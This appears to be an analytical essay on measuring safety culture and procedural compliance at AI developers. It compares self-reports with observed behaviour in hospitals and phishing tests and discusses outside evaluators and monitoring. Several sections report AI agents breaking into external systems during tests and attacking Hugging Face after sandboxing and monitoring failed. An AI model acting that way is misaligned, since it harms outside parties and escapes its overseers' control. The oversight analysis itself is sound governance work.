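Safety staff may also be highly engaged and still resign on principle. Sharma wrote warmly about his colleagues and his work in his farewell letter, and he may well have scored highly on either questionnaire until the week he left. High dedication might make resignation more likely, since someone who cares deeply about testing has more reason to object when a company cuts it short. A high score is also not a sign that the work is safe, because a pretraining team racing to finish a dangerous model could be energetic, proud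 and completely absorbed.

A developer that wanted to learn about safety would have to ask about it directly, for example whether staff have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past six months, and whether they expect managers to delay a launch if a test goes badly. Asking former staff the same questions would recover some of the answers lost to survivor bias. Even then, a survey records what people believe and report, which may differ from what they do when a test is due.

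### What the EU's code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing these questions. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

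Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to promote a "healthy risk culture". One example indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about severe risks, aware of how to do so, and familiar with the company's safety framework. Staff can meet all three conditions without feeling energetic or absorbed in their work.

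The surveys are only an example, so a signatory can promote a healthy risk culture in other ways. The measure sets no minimum response rate and doesn't require companies to publish the results. But signatories must keep track of how they manage risk and show the EU's AI Office evidence if it asks, so a company that relied on a survey might have to hand it over.

Other indicators on the list concern what the company does, including whether leaders explain the safety framework to staff, whether people can challenge decisions about risk, and whether those who assess risks have enough independence and no incentive to play them down. The list also covers whether the company reminds workers of its whistleblowing policy every year and whether it refrains from retaliating against people who share well-founded information about severe risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, lawsuits, bad reviews and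 a hostile workplace.

Under a separate measure, signatories promise that their top management will oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Leike's complaint about chips would fall under that promise, and records of computing use would be better evidence on it than survey answers.

The code's survey indicator is also open to survivor bias. Suppose 80 of 100 safety staff feel comfortable raising concerns and 20 don't. If 15 of the 20 leave, the share who feel comfortable rises from 80% to 94%, and the company looks healthier because most of the people who were afraid to speak have left. The AI Office could guard against this by asking how many safety staff have left since the previous survey. It could also compare the answers with another of the code's indicators, whether staff use the internal reporting channels and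 the company acts on what they report. If comfort rises while reports nearly stop, the office should ask to speak to the people who left.

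## Do people follow the safety procedures they say they follow?

People usually follow safety procedures less often than they say, and in some hospitals less than half as often. Surveys about safety still predict accidents to some extent, mainly when researchers average the answers of a whole team. No AI developer appears to have published figures on how often its staff complete the checks its safety rules require. The best public evidence about AI developers comes from incidents in which a check failed.

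### Hand-washing in hospitals

Hand-washing is unusually easy to study because researchers can observe a hospital ward and count how often staff clean their hands when the rules require it, and can also use a questionnaire to ask staff how often they think they do.

*A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours* (Davies, Mowbray and colleagues, 2022) found 21 studies that made this kind of comparison, nearly all about hand hygiene. People's own reports matched what observers saw on at least one measure in only four of the studies. The table gives some of the results.

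| Group and procedure | Said they complied | Observers saw |
|---|---|---|
| US home-care nurses, hand hygiene | 99.4% | 45.6% |
| Nurses at a Vietnamese hospital, hand hygiene | 97.8% | 38.8% |
| Physicians at the same hospital | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| Staff at three US hospitals, cleaning hands before putting on gloves | 88% | 42% |
| Doctors and nurses in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, hand hygiene | 74.0% | 67.7% |
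| Staff at a French university hospital, hand hygiene | 74% | 74% |
| Thai health workers, wearing a face mask correctly | 95.8% | 100% |

The US home-care nurses reported missing about six of every 1,000 occasions when they should have cleaned their hands, but observers saw them miss more than 540. The Thai health workers did slightly better at wearing masks than they claimed, perhaps because a mask stays on for hours and everyone can see it, while a nurse may need to clean her hands dozens of times a day and nobody keeps count.

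Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between what people say and what they do. In a Peruvian study, 31% of people said they washed their hands when feeding a child, but observers saw it at only 6% of feeds. Someone who washes her hands half the time might truthfully say she does it, so a share of people isn't directly comparable with a share of occasions.

People can also correctly report whether they did something but be wrong about how well they did it. Staff in an Indian intensive care unit accurately reported how often they cleaned their hands, but 92.5% said they followed all six steps of the technique, while observers saw only 65% do so. Similarly, a safety tester might remember running a required test but forget that she skipped part of it.

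Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022), in *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one’s hand hygiene compliance?*, compared self-reported and observed hand hygiene at six German hospitals. Physicians said they disinfected their hands before 93.4% of tasks that had to be sterile, such as changing a dressing, but observers put the rate at 31.7%. The gap was much smaller for disinfection after touching a patient, where physicians reported 87.5% and observers recorded 75.2%.

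A manager who relied on the survey would also not have known which profession needed more help. Nurses and physicians gave similar answers on nearly every question, but observers saw nurses comply more often in four of the five situations.

Lamping and colleagues suggest that people who don't know their own compliance rate guess something near their general average, so they overestimate most where they do worst. Their data fit that idea, but most answers were above 80%, so the gap between reported and observed compliance was bound to be widest where observed compliance was lowest. Also, about 30% of those invited chose to answer, and the observers may have watched different people.

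### How being watched changes behaviour

Observation has its own bias, because people behave better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, reviewed nine studies that compared routine open observation with a simultaneous, less obvious check, such as a disguised observer, a camera or an electronic sensor. Across the six studies they could compare, the median effect was 35.6%. If that is a proportional increase, a ward with 80% adherence under open observation would have about 59% when nobody seems to be watching.

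The effect of being observed ranged from 4.2% in an intensive care study to 65.3%, and the studies were of poor quality. The effect also faded fast. In one study, staff cleaned their hands 4.08 times an hour before an audit and 5.72 times an hour during it. About an hour after the observers left, the rate was back to 4.06.

Most of the observed rates in the table are therefore probably too high, which would make the true gap between what people say and what they do wider. Observers also miss things when a curtain blocks their view, and they may watch at unrepresentative times. *Validity of hand hygiene compliance measurement by direct observation* reviewed 71 hospital studies and found none free of bias, partly because observers did not collect data at weekends.

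### Phishing emails

Computer security allows a similar comparison, and behaviour is easier to observe there because computers can log what people do. *Why Employees (Still) Click on Phishing Links* (2020) describes a test in which a security company sent American hospital staff imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, and recorded who clicked. About six weeks later, the researchers surveyed clickers and non-clickers and analysed 397 replies from two hospital networks.

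People's stated intention to follow the security rules had no measurable relation to whether they had clicked. Their intention scores averaged 6.69 out of 7. Nearly everyone, including most of the 231 who had clicked, said they intended to comply, so the answers couldn't be used to tell careful people from careless ones.

People who felt busier were somewhat more likely to have clicked on a fake email, but the association was weak, and only 12.8% of the staff invited were in the analysis. Clicking is also an odd kind of rule-breaking, because the person has usually mistaken the fake email for a real one and may sincerely intend to follow every rule.

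Ordinary computer users do little better at describing their own habits. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) followed 122 people for six weeks and compared their survey answers with data from their computers. Only a few answers correlated with behaviour, and these were mostly about tasks that call for a specific, regular action. A developer could therefore trust an answer to "Did you sign the test report this week?" more than an answer to "Do you handle model access carefully?"

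### Why answers and behaviour differ

Some people overstate how well they behave, either to look good to whoever reads the survey or to think well of themselves. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) lists this among the well-known problems of security surveys, along with people's difficulty remembering what they did and predicting what they would do. Anonymity should make people less likely to exaggerate to impress a manager, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

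People have particular trouble remembering whether they did routine tasks. A nurse who cleans her hands 40 times in a shift and forgets another 40 times has no reason to remember the times she forgot, because she didn't notice them. She may remember what she usually intends to do and report that instead.

When a rule is unclear, an employee can say they follow it, an observer can say they don't, and both can be right by their own reading of it. Suppose a developer requires engineers to run hacking tests in an "isolated" environment. One engineer thinks this means a simulated network, and another thinks it means a machine with no route to the internet. Both would answer "always" if a survey asked how often they follow the rule, but only the second does what the rule's author probably meant.

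A heavy workload can keep people from following procedures they sincerely intend to follow. *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines* (2010) pooled 96 studies, some based on observation and others on self-report, and found a median compliance rate of 40%. Compliance was usually lower when staff were busy. If cleaning her hands takes 20 seconds and a nurse should do it 100 times in a shift, following the rule takes 33 minutes, which she may not have on a busy ward.

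The same review found that staff washed their hands 47% of the time after touching a patient but only 21% of the time before. They also washed more often after dirty tasks. This is probably partly because washing afterwards protects the staff themselves, while washing beforehand protects the patient. Many safety procedures at AI developers protect people outside the company, so staff may feel less urgency about them than about a fire alarm.

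Staff cannot follow some rules without automation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after it found the January break-in. At one minute each, reading them all would have taken about 4,000 people a full working year. If a rule required staff to review every transcript, they would have to automate the review or break the rule on a large scale.

The remedy depends on why people's reports differ from what they do. Anonymous surveys help when people overstate their compliance to look good, and records made at the time help when people misremember. A clearer rule helps people who misunderstood it, but people who understand it and are too busy to follow it need more time, more staff or better tools.

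### When one person answers both questions

Researchers often ask the same people about their attitudes to safety and about their behaviour, then report a strong correlation between the two. This method can produce a correlation even when attitudes and behaviour are barely related, because someone who tends to give favourable answers will give them to both questions. *What goes around comes around* notes that most studies of compliance with security rules rely on survey data.

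Let ρ be the true correlation between attitude and behaviour. Let v be how much people vary in their tendency to answer favourably, measured as a variance, where real differences in attitude and in behaviour each have a variance of 1. If the tendency is unrelated to either, and affects both answers equally, the correlation between the answers is

r = (ρ + v)/(1 + v).

If ρ is 0.1 and v is 0.5, r is 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. If the researchers instead compare the attitude answers with an accurate log of behaviour, the correlation is 0.1/√1.5, or about 0.08. The employees and their behaviour are the same in both cases, but attitudes seem to matter a great deal in the first study and hardly at all in the second.

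In the phishing study, answers about attitudes, social pressure and ability explained about 40% of the variation in people's stated intention to comply, which was measured on the same form. The full model explained only about 4% of the variation in clicking. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since a single click depends partly on luck, but earlier studies had found that intention predicted self-reported compliance.

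### What safety-climate surveys predict

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety in practice. A questionnaire might include a question about whether managers would stop work over a safety concern at any time or only when an inspector is visiting. Such a questionnaire is closer to the concerns of safety staff than one about engagement.

In 2009, Michael Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety and found a corrected correlation of about −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. Assuming a bell curve, about 63% of groups in the worse half for safety climate would have more accidents than the median, compared with 37% of groups in the better half. Individuals' views of the climate correlated much more weakly with accidents, at about −0.14. A team's average score is more useful than one person's because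 averaging cancels out much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people.

Safety climate correlated more strongly with safe behaviour (around 0.5) than with accidents. Employees usually rated their own behaviour, so a tendency to give favourable answers probably explains part of the difference. Accidents are also rare and depend on chance, which would weaken their link with safety climate even if every answer were accurate.

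A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that earlier injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted later injuries. People who have watched a colleague get hurt may reasonably conclude that their employer doesn't take safety seriously. Climate still predicted injuries, and employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor. The link weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed by then.

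Injury records can be as misleading as surveys. In 2008, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury logs of 38 construction companies with medical claims from the same site. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at companies with a good one.

Suppose a company with a poor safety climate has 200 injuries and one with a good safety climate has 100. At those rates, the first would log 38 and the second 53, so the logs would make the more dangerous company look safer. A regulator that compared AI developers by how many incidents they disclosed could make the same mistake and penalise the company that looked hardest for problems.

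Surveys sometimes uncover accidents that are missing from employers' records. In a 2010 study by Probst and Armando Estrada, 425 employees in fairly dangerous industries described about 2.5 accidents they had not reported to their employer for every one they had reported. People may exaggerate how carefully they follow rules but still tell a researcher, in confidence, about an accident they hid from their boss.

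Nuclear power is a closer comparison for AI developers, because the worst accidents are too rare to use as a measure of safety. In 2014, Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes reported on a safety-culture survey of more than 2,800 people at 63 US nuclear plants. They compared the answers with independent records of plant performance, such as unplanned shutdowns and the regulator's inspection results. Plants with better survey scores tended to have better records on several measures, but not all, and the links were modest.

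With only 63 plants, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.25, positive or negative, about one time in 20, so someone who checks many performance measures should expect a few correlations like this by chance. The study can't show that a better culture caused the better records, but because the records came from outside the survey, favourable answers alone can't have produced the link. AI developers would be harder to study this way because there are only a handful of them and they don't publish comparable records.

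### Developers who felt faster

Software developers can also misjudge their own work by a wide margin. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the developers could use AI for.

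Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20% overall. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues had screen recordings to check how people worked, and random assignment let them compare similar tasks with and without AI. The trial therefore shows that people's general impression at the end of a study can contradict their own reports on individual tasks, not that every self-report is worthless. This is a good reason to ask safety staff for a record of each check rather than a yearly estimate.

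The programmers in the trial maintained open-source software and did not work at AI developers, although their technical work was similar. They were also judging their speed rather than whether they had followed a rule. But they had little obvious reason to lie, so the trial suggests that skilled, honest people can be wrong about their own work even when the question is simple.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. By February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial, with a plausible range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal. Some developers and tasks had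 dropped out of the comparison, and the speedup could be much higher among them, for example if the people who benefited most from AI refused to work without it.

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but there were reasons to doubt the size of the gain. METR (2026) asked about value instead of speed because the two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build a dashboard she would never have built by hand, but it may not be worth much.

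### Which procedures lapsed at OpenAI and Anthropic

The 2026 incidents show failures in at least three human procedures: setting up tests safely, watching them run, and reviewing the results promptly.

At Anthropic, the first lapse was that people left a live internet connection in cybersecurity tests. Either nobody checked the connections before the tests began, or the check was not good enough to find the mistake.

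Review was also slow. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July 2026, the earliest from April, but did not find a fourth, which dated from January, until August. The company had the evidence all along, but apparently no procedure had led anyone to review it in time.

At OpenAI, the main lapse was in monitoring. Its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. Its executives had reportedly dismissed an earlier warning about monitoring from two employees.

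It is harder to say whether anyone broke a rule. If Anthropic had a written requirement to check every test environment for an internet connection, somebody didn't follow it, and more reminders might help. If it had no such requirement, everyone may have followed an inadequate procedure, and only a new rule would help. Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's habit of fixing problems as they arise is mostly about missing precautions, which a compliance survey would not detect.

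Even conscientious staff will let some mistakes through if they run enough tests. Suppose engineers accidentally give one test environment in 50 an internet connection, and skip the final check one time in 20. If the two mistakes are unrelated, one test in 1,000 will run with an open connection that nobody has noticed. A company that runs 10,000 tests would have about ten such cases, even though its engineers could truthfully say they did the check 95% of the time.

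The companies' incident reports are also self-reports. Anthropic had to admit that it had been too confident in its first explanation of its models' behaviour. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Hindustan Times reports that the inquiry was limited and that there was some disagreement inside the company over its scope. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, worried that METR would see too little.

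### Ways to check compliance

A developer can check its staff's compliance in several ways, and the hospital studies help to show where each is weak.

| Check | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Records and logs | Whether a step happened, and when | A log of a test doesn't show that anyone understood the result |
| Announced audits | Whether a sample of work followed the rules | Staff can prepare, and may relax afterwards |
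| Unannounced tests | What people do when they don't know anyone is checking | They cover only the situations the tester thought of |
| Resident outside assessors | How people make decisions from day to day | The company may limit what they see, and they may grow close to its staff |

Records are cheap and cover every day. But the electronic systems that hospitals use to monitor hand hygiene mostly detect only some of the occasions when staff should clean their hands, and can't measure how well they do it. Similarly, a developer's log could show that a manager followed the procedure by opening a safety report at 9:02 and approving the launch at 9:03, but she can't have read much of the report in that time.

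Training records are even weaker evidence that people follow safety procedures. The phishing study cites earlier research in which mandatory training made little difference to how often hospital staff clicked on fake emails. A 100% completion rate for a developer's safety course therefore doesn't show that staff do what the course taught.

An auditor can detect a common problem with a small random sample. If staff skipped a required check in 5% of test runs, a random sample of 60 runs would give her about a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If they skipped it in 1% of runs, she would need about 300 runs for the same chance. If the developer let its staff choose which runs to show her, it could hide the problem completely.

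Unannounced tests avoid much of the Hawthorne effect. A developer could put a harmless fault in a test environment and see whether the final check catches it. It could also plant a fake but alarming transcript and time how long the transcript takes to reach someone with the power to stop the test. This would measure the speed of review, which was too slow at Anthropic, without waiting for another real incident.

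Secret checks can damage trust, however. Purssell and colleagues note that the World Health Organization doesn't recommend covert observation of hand hygiene, because staff who discover it may become resentful. After OpenAI's dismissals, its employees might reasonably suspect that an unannounced test was a trap. The company could tell everyone that it will run such tests, without saying when, and promise not to discipline anyone who fails.

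Punishing low scores can also make the scores less accurate. Purssell and colleagues report that hospitals often publish inflated compliance rates, and that some take punitive action when the rates fall. Staff know the high rates aren't realistic but still have to discuss them as if they were. A developer that tied bonuses to perfect safety records would probably get perfect records even if staff didn't always follow the procedures.

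### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Assessors who work inside a company could check things that logs and occasional audits miss, such as whether a manager discouraged someone from delaying a test. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the removed information.

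UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank can't lawfully send its inspectors home for asking questions it dislikes, whereas Anthropic invited METR voluntarily and could presumably withdraw the access. Six people also can't watch much of a company with about 5,300 employees, so they will depend heavily on records and on people who are willing to talk to them.

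METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. The last restriction could matter a great deal, because some safety researchers fear designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. METR could still examine a finished model's written reasoning, but it might learn about a worrying design much later than the staff who built it.

Other assessors have less freedom than METR, which is at the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Assessors at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.

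Financial ties can compromise an assessor even when it has good access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which would rule out, for example, holding its shares or taking its funding. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, directly. It also reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR from a report that angers Anthropic.

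OpenAI has been less open about its terms, and METR says the company redacted some findings from their pilot. Reuters had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, fearing leaks of trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

A company may reasonably fear that a detailed account of a safety failure would reveal how its model works. But if the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can also redact an embarrassing lapse. A third party trusted by both sides could read the disputed passages and rule on each redaction.

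The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be the most valuable of these for checking compliance. An assessor could ask ten engineers separately to describe the last three tests they ran, then compare their answers with the logs. If the engineers say they always check for an internet connection but the logs show they check half the time, she can ask whether they forgot, misunderstood the rule or had no time.
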